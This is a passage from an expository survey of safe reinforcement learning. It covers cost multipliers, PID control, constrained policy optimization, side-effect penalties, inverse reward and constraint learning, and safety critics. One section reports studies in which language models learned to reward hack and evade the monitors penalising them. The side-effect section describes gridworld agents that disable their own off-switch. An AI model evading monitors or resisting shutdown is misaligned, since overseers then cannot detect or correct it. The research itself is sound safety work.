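This matters less when there are policies between the extremes. Suppose the delivery robot also had a medium policy, with a return of 9.5 and a cost of 20. Any fixed multiplier between 0.05 and about 0.23 would make it the best choice, and its return would be close to that of the best possible mixture, which would now be 9.75. A robot that can vary its speed continuously may have many such policies. The problem is worst when the robot must choose between two very different courses of action, such as two routes.

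Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the multiplier λ after training. During training, they give the network the current λ as an extra input, so that it learns the best behaviour for every value. In use, the agent keeps measuring its cost and updating λ, and the network responds immediately. For the delivery robot with η = 0.01, each fast trip exceeds the cost limit by 5 and raises λ by 0.05, while each slow trip falls 20 below the limit and lowers λ by 0.2. Starting with λ at zero, the robot makes four fast trips, which raise λ to 0.2, then one slow trip, which returns it to zero, and the cycle repeats. The average cost is 25 and the average return is 9.2.

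They prove that, under conditions similar to those of the zero-gap theorem, an agent run this way meets its limits in the long run with probability one. Its return falls short of the best possible by a small amount, which shrinks as the step size does. In a simulated test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

An ordinary training loop also alternates between policies, but more slowly, because the network has to relearn its behaviour each time the multiplier crosses the threshold. In the three-state problem, the policy switched about 8,000 practice runs after λ passed 1, and λ overshot in the meantime. The designer also can't just stop the loop and deploy its current policy. For the delivery robot, that would be either the fast policy, with a cost of 30, or the slow one, with a return of 6. Choosing at random among all the networks saved during training would restore the right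 average, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing them all impractical.

### Why multipliers oscillate

The simple update rule adds each batch's excess over the limit to a running total and sets the multiplier in proportion to that total. In the following made-up sequence, the limit is 25 and the cost falls steadily.

| Update | Average cost | Excess over 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
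| 1 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | −20 | 0 |

When the cost falls to the limit at the third update, the multiplier is at its highest, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost down. By the fifth update, the agent is far more cautious than it needs to be, and the penalty has disappeared. The agent starts taking risks again, the cost climbs past the limit, and the multiplier has to build up from zero before it has any effect. The cost and the multiplier then oscillate, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

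Engineers know this pattern from thermostats and cruise control, where they call a rule that responds only to the accumulated error integral control. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the usual cure, a controller with proportional, integral and derivative terms (PID):

λ = max(0, K_P·excess + K_I·running total + K_D·recent rise in cost)

The three constants K set the strength of each term. The proportional term depends only on the current excess, so in the example it falls from 20 to 10 to 0 while the running total is still growing. The derivative term applies whenever the cost is rising, even below the limit, so the penalty can increase before a violation. It ignores falling costs because the designer has no reason to slow the decrease. The integral term is still needed because without it the penalty would vanish at the limit and the cost would rise again.

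Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. With the simple rule, a larger step size reduced the oscillations, but at the highest settings the multiplier swung between extremes and returns fell. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of step sizes while keeping returns relatively high, and adding the derivative term removed the overshoot. The designer still has to choose three constants, and their best values depend on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the correct λ by ten. To deal with this, they rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's, and training then went almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

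### Applying the limit to every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't wait for a multiplier to catch up. It looks for the best new policy among those close to the current one, and accepts only candidates whose predicted cost is within the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, write the condition in roughly this form:

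current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d

If the current policy has a harm score of 24 and the limit is 25, the update may raise the predicted score by at most 1. The prediction comes from data that the current policy collected, so it is reliable only for small changes. The search therefore stays close to that policy.

According to Stooke and colleagues, CPO's theory guarantees that every policy during training nearly satisfies the limit, whereas with a Lagrangian method this is guaranteed only at the end. CPO's guarantee depends on approximations, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety-Gymnasium* that these sometimes lead to bad updates. Each CPO update also takes more computation, including a step-by-step search for a change small enough to satisfy the condition.

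### What the benchmarks found

In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves around an arena and incurs a cost for touching hazards. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO on these tasks, and these methods became the usual baseline. Safety Gym depended on a software package that its developers stopped updating after 2021. Ji and colleagues built a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which added new robots, tasks with speed limits, tasks for teams of agents, and more realistic camera images.

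Ji and colleagues found that in the speed-limit tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, reduced measured harm by 98% and return by 45% compared with plain PPO. Navigating among randomly placed hazards was harder. The simple Lagrangian method oscillated more than CPO and produced more episodes far above the limit. PID control reduced the number of such episodes.

Their averages are less favourable to the more elaborate methods. Across 20 navigation tasks, the average cost exceeded the limit on 6 tasks for the simple Lagrangian method, 11 for PID and 12 for CPO. The simple method sometimes stayed within the limit by doing much less of the task. When a simulated car had to reach a series of goals, the simple method earned 43% of the unconstrained agent's return and used 39% of the allowed cost. CPO earned 78% of the unconstrained agent's return but incurred 163% of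 the allowed cost.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, revised in March 2026, asked how close automatic updates come to the best fixed multiplier. They took eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, to trace how much return each level of cost could buy. They then picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two limits per task, and compared it with the simple update rule (which they call gradient ascent) and with PID. With 10 random starting points, or seeds, for each setting, the study took 2,480 training runs. These are the results for three of the tasks, with return first and cost second:

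| Task | Limit | Best fixed λ | Simple update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |

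No method was best for every task and limit. Across the 16 combinations, the simple update had the highest return within the limit seven times, PID six times and the fixed multiplier twice. In the remaining combination, PointGoal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. Changing only the limit often changed the ranking. On PointCircle, for example, the fixed multiplier was best at a limit of 10 and PID was best at 25.

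Even with a fixed multiplier chosen after a sweep of 25 values, the average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases. On PointCircle, it was well below the limit, at 4.8 against 25. A sudden flip like the delivery robot's could produce a gap like this, although Spoor and colleagues attribute a similar one to smoothing the curves they used to choose the multipliers.

Spoor and colleagues tried PID with only one set of constants and with the derivative term switched off, so their results are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned controller would do. They also used PPO for all the main results, and preliminary runs with a different type of algorithm gave differently shaped trade-offs between return and cost. They recommend testing each method at several cost limits, since a result at 25, the usual choice, may not hold at 10.

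### A newer correction

Belouadah and colleagues try to shorten the delay before the penalty takes effect. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), adds a second term to the multiplier whenever the cost is over the limit. This term is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the network's weights, to avoid overshooting. It disappears once the agent is back within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

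Among 12 methods tested on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds per task, CSPO had the highest return within the limit on all four navigation tasks. In the button-pressing task with the simplest robot, its return was 10.15, 12% higher than the simple Lagrangian method's 9.05, and both methods stayed within the limit (24.4 and 24.1). On PointGoal, CSPO led the next-best method within the limit by only 3% (23.79 against 23.12), and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

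On HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, CSPO had a return of 2,008, while PID had a return of 2,798 and also kept within the limit. CSPO has a setting for how aggressively it corrects violations, and the researchers used one value for navigation and another for the speed-limit tasks, so some of CSPO's advantage may come from tuning. PID's results on PointGoal suggest how much such choices matter. Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 6.4 and a harm score of 25.1, whereas Spoor and colleagues, training for the same limit, got a return of 24.7 and a harm score of 30.8.

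### What an average limit permits

The delivery robot meets its limit of 25 on average but exceeds it on four trips out of five. Each fast trip has a cost of 30, and the slow trips bring the average down. An agent with a cost of zero on 99 trips and 2,500 on the hundredth has the same average. Because the limit applies to the expected total cost, both policies count as safe, and training favors neither unless their returns differ.

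A stricter limit helps only partly. Lowering it from 25 to 15 reduces the best mixture's return by 1.6, to 7.6, and the robot still drives fast on 40% of trips, each with a cost of 30. Only a limit of 5 removes the fast trips altogether. A designer who cares about the worst trips needs a limit on those, such as one on the average cost of the worst 5%.

Some methods include a running total of harm in the state, so that the agent can take past harm into account when it acts. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues makes the reward infinitely negative once the allowed harm is used up, to keep almost every run within the limit. The 2026 paper's own method uses a bounded adjustment instead, which makes it possible to prove upper bounds on the total violation and on the return lost during learning.

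Discounting can also hide harm, because the standard definition discounts costs in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps into an episode counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by applying their limit to the undiscounted cost of each episode.

The average also covers many training runs, while a designer usually deploys the policy from only one. In Spoor and colleagues' results for HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier did best, with an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation across ten seeds was 428, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that a particular run is more likely to comply.

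None of these figures include the harm done earlier in training, because Spoor and colleagues averaged over the last 5% of training and Belouadah and colleagues over the last 100 rounds. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge generally assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real warehouse breaks glasses until the multiplier is high enough.

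## Who decides what counts as harm?

Every calculation so far has started from a list of harms the designer had already written. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of stating a safety constraint, each of which starts from either a cost function or a set of unsafe states. The proofs about penalty size also start from a list. They show that the best policy avoids the listed states, so their usefulness depends on the list.

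An incomplete list can do more harm than no list. Suppose the cabinet robot's long route crosses a freshly painted floor that the designer forgot about. Without a penalty, the robot takes the short route and breaks a glass on one trip in five. A penalty of 20 per broken glass makes it take the long route, and it spoils the paint on every trip.

A list of harms can also be wrong. An engineer might count any contact between a robot and a person as a failure, because in a warehouse contact usually means a collision. If the robot's job is to help patients out of bed, that rule forbids the task, and a larger penalty only makes the robot stay further from the bed.

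Some harms depend on context. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is needless. A designer can't just add "broken egg" to a list of penalized states, because it is a failure for a robot delivering groceries and a necessary step for one that cooks.

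### Treating the reward as evidence

One response is to treat the stated reward as an incomplete description of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward does not discourage driving through it.

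Their method asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write the reward she wrote. It scores a route by multiplying the number of squares of each terrain by a weight for that terrain and adding up the results. If w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote and w is a candidate for what she really wants, the probability of w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before considering Alice's choice. φ̃ is the number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses on the training map when it follows her reward. β measures how good a designer she is assumed to be. Z(w) prevents a candidate from seeming more probable merely because it scores every route highly.

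A candidate that rewards grass gets a low probability, since Alice's reward produces routes that avoid grass. The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero. The lava weight is multiplied by this count, so every value of the weight explains Alice's choice equally well. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the agent keeps the range of lava weights it started with.

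Uncertainty alone doesn't change the route. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward, each move subtracts 1, and the reward for crossing a lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The direct route takes four moves and crosses one lava square, while a detour over dirt takes six moves. The direct route still has the higher expected reward, 6 compared with 4.

| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
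|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| +10 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |
| Worst case | −4 | 4 |

An agent that maximises the average drives through the lava, exactly as it would if it took the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the agent choose the route with the best worst-case outcome, which is the detour.

The agent avoids the lava because it is unfamiliar, and it would avoid a harmless new pavement for the same reason. If the unfamiliar terrain's true weight is 0, the agent loses 2 points per trip by avoiding it. If the weight is +10, it loses 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better than caution alone.

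Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. Adding the same constant to every route's terrain counts doesn't change which route is best on average, but it can change which is best in the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes comparing each state's reward with that of some baseline features. If the baseline is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In the 2017 tests, using the average terrain counts from training as the baseline worked best, possibly because the training and test maps were similar.

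Those tests used small grids, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the harder version, the robot had no lava category and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious agent still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target and hide that the terrain was new.

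Krakovna and colleagues object that the method assumes the stated reward produces good behaviour in the training environment. It can therefore allow for a harm that was absent from training, but not for one that was present and overlooked. If Alice's training map had contained the glass cabinet and she had forgotten to penalise breakage, φ̃ would include 0.2 broken glasses per trip, and the inference would treat those breakages as part of what she wanted.

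### Penalising change instead of listed harms

Another approach is to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. Researchers call unwanted changes side effects. At each step, the agent receives

r(s,a) − β·d(s_now; s_base)

where s_base is a baseline state, d measures how far the present state has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is chosen well, the penalty outweighs the few moves saved by walking through a vase but not the large reward for an omelette.

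The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The robot could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the sushi. It usually left the sushi alone when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it took the sushi off the belt, because a customer eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state.

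A second possible baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. It allows the customer to eat, but it creates a different problem called offsetting. In another test, a vase was about to fall off a belt, and the robot earned 50 points for removing it. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so every step with the vase intact counted as a deviation. The robot therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

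The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot incurs no further penalty. If the robot places a vase on a moving belt, the damage comes several steps later, so the method also simulates what would happen if the robot then did nothing more.

#### Relative reachability

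Krakovna and colleagues then needed a measure of change. They let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent can get there immediately and lower if it would take many steps or might fail. An early candidate simply asked whether the agent could return to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, and so does breaking a hundred, so both incur the maximum penalty. Relative reachability looks at all the states that the agent could otherwise have reached:

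d(s_now; s_base) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s_base; s) − R(s_now; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states, and the max counts only losses. In a gridworld (a simulation on a small grid of squares), a robot had to move a box out of its way. The shortest path pushed the box into a corner, from which nobody could retrieve it. A slightly longer path pushed it to one side. A robot penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline took the short path, because both pushes made an exact return impossible. A robot penalised using relative reachability took the longer path, because a box in the corner rules out many more future states.

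The formula gives every state the same weight, so each further harm can count for less than the one before. Suppose a room contains ten glasses, each either whole or broken, and a robot that can reach every square and break any glass. Breaking the first glass makes half of all states unreachable, a loss of 0.5. Breaking the second rules out half of the remainder, and the tenth adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has broken nine glasses has almost no incentive to spare the last one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about and learning those weights from human feedback, which again relies on human judgements of harm.

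The measure is also impractical to compute exactly outside toy environments. A room with eight squares and ten glasses has 8,192 states and about 67 million pairs of states to compare.

#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

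PENALTY(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ·PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i is the best return available under auxiliary reward i, and ∅ means doing nothing. SCALE is the sum of the Q_i(s,∅), and dividing by it ensures that doubling all the auxiliary rewards doesn't double the penalty. Suppose the agent could get returns of 8 and 4 on two auxiliary goals by doing nothing now, but 2 and 5 after some action. PENALTY is 6 + 1 = 7 and SCALE is 12, so with λ = 0.67 the agent's reward for the action is reduced by 0.67 × 7/12, or about 0.39.

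The auxiliary goals do not have to describe anything people want. Turner and colleagues created each goal by assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects in their test. They argue that breaking things interferes with most goals, so an agent that keeps many random goals attainable probably also preserves what the designer wants.

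The formula takes an absolute value, so it penalises gains in the auxiliary returns as well as losses. In one gridworld, the robot will soon be switched off unless it disables the switch. Disabling it reduces none of the auxiliary returns and raises most of them, because a robot that stays on can do more. Versions that penalised only losses therefore disabled the switch. The full method left the switch alone and was the only one of the seven agents tested to achieve the best outcome in all five gridworlds.

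The comparison also had to cover more than one step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, an agent that earns 1 per step for staying on expects a return of 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step first. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, instead of a figure close to 250, and the version that used this comparison failed the test.

Turner and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over relative reachability to its baseline and its use of the absolute value. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two changes.

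#### What the penalties still take for granted

Penalising gains can block useful change. For example, a robot that repairs a broken lift makes many goals easier to achieve, and the formula penalises it for each of them. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal also ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary return to zero. PENALTY then equalled SCALE and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

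Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means a crash. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no change, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point for judging performance, which Kosoy proposed in 2021: an agent that hands every decision to a human. In the car, this agent would give a human the wheel rather than do nothing.

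Someone also has to choose the strength of the penalty, β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. They could do this because researchers know what the right behavior is in a gridworld. A designer who could write such a measure for a real house would have much less need for a general side-effect penalty.

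Recent work still uses a baseline but changes other parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only negative changes, a choice that led Turner and colleagues' agents to disable the switch. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an action's harm rate relative to a reference action. This suits medicine, where a doctor might compare surgery with a less invasive treatment, but somebody still has to choose the reference.

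In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) name three weaknesses of attainable utility preservation: it needs the best possible return for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to set λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary returns with scores from several overseers, which can be any programs that rate actions. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action. They update λ much like a Lagrange multiplier in training, but after every step while the agent is in use. λ rises when the loss, a measure of the harm just observed, exceeds a target rate α, and falls otherwise. They prove that the average loss falls to α or below in the long run if the baseline action never causes a loss and the penalty distinguishes every other action from it.

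They tested the method on a text adventure with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, using a language model as the agent and five weaker models as overseers. Without the penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 for always choosing the least harmful option.

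The overseers didn't have to agree on what counts as harm, but the loss used to adjust λ was calculated from the 13 listed categories. The game had no "do nothing" action, so the researchers used the option with the fewest listed violations as the baseline. Overman and Bayati add that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Learning the list from people

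A designer who can't write down what is harmful may still be able to show it through examples. In inverse constraint learning, an algorithm receives a reward function and recordings of an expert pursuing that reward safely. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes this as looking for behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert avoided.

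*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a loop with two alternating steps. One trains a policy π̂ to maximise the reward under the current estimate of the constraint. The other looks for the cost function that best separates this policy from the expert's policy π_E:

ĉ = the c that maximises J(π̂, c) − J(π_E, c)

where J(π, c) is the total cost of a policy under c. Suppose the expert always takes the long route around the glass cabinet. In the first round, the learner has no constraint and takes the short route. The second step then assigns a cost to the two squares beside the cabinet, which the learner crosses and the expert doesn't. In the next round, the learner takes the long route as well, and no cost function can separate the two policies.

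Many other constraints fit the demonstrations equally well. A ban on only the left square, or only the right one, would also block the short route. If the robot is later sent to fetch something from the right square, a ban on the left square alone lets it approach from the far end, while the other constraints forbid the errand. The demonstrations also don't show how bad breakage is. The long route is best for any penalty above 10 per glass, so an expert who sets the penalty at 11 behaves exactly like one who sets it at 1,000. And if a dangerous staircase is in a corner that no task requires the robot to visit, neither policy goes there and the algorithm learns nothing about it.

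An expert's demonstrations can fit more than one reward function or constraint. Researchers call this partial identifiability, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) examines it. Demonstrating several tasks under the same constraint narrows the possibilities, because each task gives the expert a reason to go somewhere new. Some alternatives will remain, however, unless the tasks together give the expert a reason to approach every danger.

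An algorithm that matches the expert's behaviour perfectly may still not recover the failure set. The expert avoids the whole backward reachable tube, which includes both the failure set and the states from which failure is inevitable. A careful driver, for example, avoids both collisions and speeds that make a collision inevitable, so an algorithm trained only on careful driving can't distinguish the two.

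This is an advantage on the same road, because the learned constraint already allows for braking distance, but the constraint transfers badly to other conditions. A constraint learned on a dry road would allow the car to travel at 10 metres per second when it is 15 metres from a pedestrian, because it can stop in time. On ice, the car needs 25 metres to stop from that speed, so the same constraint would permit a collision.

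The learner also assumes that the expert is competent. If the expert took the long route out of habit, the algorithm would still forbid the short one. The lack of unsafe examples adds to the difficulty, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses this problem directly.

People can provide such examples by labeling recorded situations as harmful or harmless. A network learns to predict the labels, and its predictions determine the penalty. Labels can cover a collision that no expert would demonstrate, but somebody must first record or simulate one. Krakovna and colleagues think it is unclear how well an agent can learn a general rule against side effects from human oversight, because that depends on how varied the examples are.

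### When the agent learns to avoid the detector

A learned cost and a camera used to spot broken glass are both detectors. The agent is penalised when the detector flags harm, which may not be when harm occurs. Training reduces the number of flags, either by making the agent's behaviour safer or by shifting it to situations where the detector misses harm.

Suppose a harmful shortcut gains the agent 2 points, and the agent loses 20 points each time a detector reports one. One detector misses 20% of harmful acts at random. The agent can't predict which ones, so every shortcut has an expected penalty of 16 points and isn't worth taking. A second detector misses only 5%, but always in the same blind spot. A shortcut there gains 2 points with no penalty, so the best policy takes all its shortcuts there. Raising the penalty to 2,000 doesn't change the best policy, because the detector never reports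 those acts.

The more accurate detector is therefore worse for training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found the same pattern with language models. The researchers penalised models whenever a monitor reported reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Each monitor was either a second language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The models consistently learned to reward hack and evade the monitors. Simulated monitors with lower accuracy but uncorrelated errors gave better results.

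A second detector can reveal that a model has learned to evade the first. *hacktrace* (2026) penalised shortcuts in computer code using a detector based on the wording of the files. Late in training, that detector missed nearly all the remaining shortcuts, while a second detector, not used in the penalty, still flagged most of them. Adding the second detector to the penalty might not solve the problem, because it also gave higher scores to some honest code, which the penalty would then discourage, and the model might learn to evade it too.

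An agent has to avoid the harm to avoid the signal when it has no easier way to lower the signal. A robot penalised for high torque in its own motor usually has to reduce the torque, unless it can interfere with the sensor. In the blind-spot example, if reaching the blind spot took three extra moves, each with a penalty of 1, the shortcut would lose a point and the agent would stop taking it. Evasion can also become easier as an agent grows more capable, so a detector that worked for one agent may fail for its successor.

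Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a partial defence with two sensors. Both identified the terrain correctly in training, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Alice's reward would have been the same in training whichever sensor it relied on, so the cautious agent gave full credit only where the sensors agreed, and it drove to the real target. This defence helps only when the sensors fail in different ways.

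### Is a cost easier to specify than a reward?

Researchers disagree about how much a separate cost function simplifies the designer's job. Some point out that it has to cover only what the agent must not do, so the same rule against collisions can serve a delivery robot, a cleaning robot and a guide robot, each with a different reward. The designer can also set a limit on harm instead of choosing how heavily to weigh it against reward. Wachi and colleagues describe methods that accept constraints written in formal logic or plain language. They consider plain language promising because the general public can use it and language models have improved greatly.

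Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* likewise compares the difficulty of writing safety constraints by hand for complex problems with that of designing rewards. Turner and colleagues developed their penalty partly because they did not want to assume that a designer can specify every relevant constraint.

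Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between writing one rule and knowing that a list of rules is complete. "Do not exceed this torque" is easier to write than a reward for walking well, and for an industrial arm in a closed cage, a few such rules may cover nearly everything that can go wrong. In a home, each rule may be just as easy to write, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete. A plain-language instruction not to damage anything valuable shortens the list, but it relies on a trained model to identify what is valuable, and that model can be wrong or gamed like any other detector.

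Methods without a separate cost function also need somebody to decide what counts as harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' method calculates the penalty automatically, but somebody must still tell the agent which states are unsafe.

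## How can an agent predict harm it has not yet caused?

An agent learns nothing from a penalty for a listed harm until the harm occurs. The cabinet robot receives its first penalty when it breaks its first glass, and until then its rewards give it no reason to treat the squares beside the cabinet differently from any others. Similarly, a self-driving car that learned this way would have to hit a pedestrian before it learned to avoid pedestrians.

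*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent learning by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one, unless somebody gives it prior knowledge. People can often predict the harm without trying the action. For example, chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever touched, because they know enough to predict the result.

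The agent also has to predict further ahead than the next step. In the video game Pong, the mistake that loses a point can come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past the paddle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, give this as a reason not to rely on a cost limit for each step. An action can have zero cost when taken and still lead to a state the agent can't escape in one move. They therefore limit the total future cost the agent predicts from each state it visits.

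### A Q-function for harm

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability of future failure after an action. It works like an ordinary Q-function, with failure in place of reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by an equation that refers to itself:

Q_risk(s,a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′,a′)]

Here c(s) is 1 if the state s is in the failure set and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over possible next states and actions. In a failed state, the risk is 1, and the second term is 0 because the episode ends. In any other state, the risk is the average risk at the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ_risk. If γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability of ever failing.

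Suppose a delivery robot is on a landing at the top of a ramp that ends at a flight of stairs. The example has three states: the landing, the ramp and the bottom of the stairs, which is the only failure state. On the landing, the robot can wait or roll forward. The ramp is too steep for its brakes, so once it rolls forward, it falls down the stairs at the next time step whatever it does. We set γ_risk to 0.9, start every estimate at zero, and recalculate each one from the previous round's estimates.

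| Round | Bottom of the stairs | On the ramp, any action | On the landing, rolling forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The designer labelled only the bottom of the stairs as harmful. After two rounds, the estimate shows that the ramp is dangerous too, although nobody specified that the robot cannot recover once it is on the ramp. After three rounds, the estimate also shows that the decision to roll forward is dangerous, which is the last point at which the robot can avoid the fall.

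The true probability of falling after rolling forward is 1, but discounting lowers the risk score to 0.81. The error grows with distance from the failure. A certain failure 22 steps away has a risk score of just under 0.1, so an agent that rejects only actions scoring above 0.1 would take the action that leads to it. If γ_risk is raised to 0.99, the score stays above 0.1 up to 229 steps away. But Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that too high a value raises risk scores over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places become hard to tell apart.

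The estimate also depends on what the robot will do later. Suppose its policy on the landing is to roll forward 20% of the time and wait otherwise. The risk of waiting, q, then satisfies q = 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8q), so q is about 0.52. Waiting is harmless in itself, but this robot will probably roll forward soon afterwards. Under a policy that never rolls forward, the risk of waiting is zero. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behaviour of policies that it already restricts. If they used all the clumsy behaviour from early training, even cautious actions would look dangerous.

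When the critic is a neural network, training moves its output for each recorded state and action towards the right-hand side of the equation.

### Subtracting predicted danger from the reward

The simplest use of a danger estimate is to penalize the agent for approaching danger, before any harm occurs. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) train a classifier, called a fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. Whenever the agent fails, they label the last few states before the failure as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. They then subtract λ·F(s′) from the usual learning target for the agent's Q-function, where F is the predicted probability of catastrophe and λ sets the size of the penalty.

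They tested the fear model on a toy problem in which a player walks on a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands. If it goes too far up, it falls off the far edge. Turning back near the top solves the problem. A standard deep Q-network, which is a neural network trained to estimate Q-values, learned to avoid the edge at first, but with further training it began always walking uphill and kept falling. With the fear model, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

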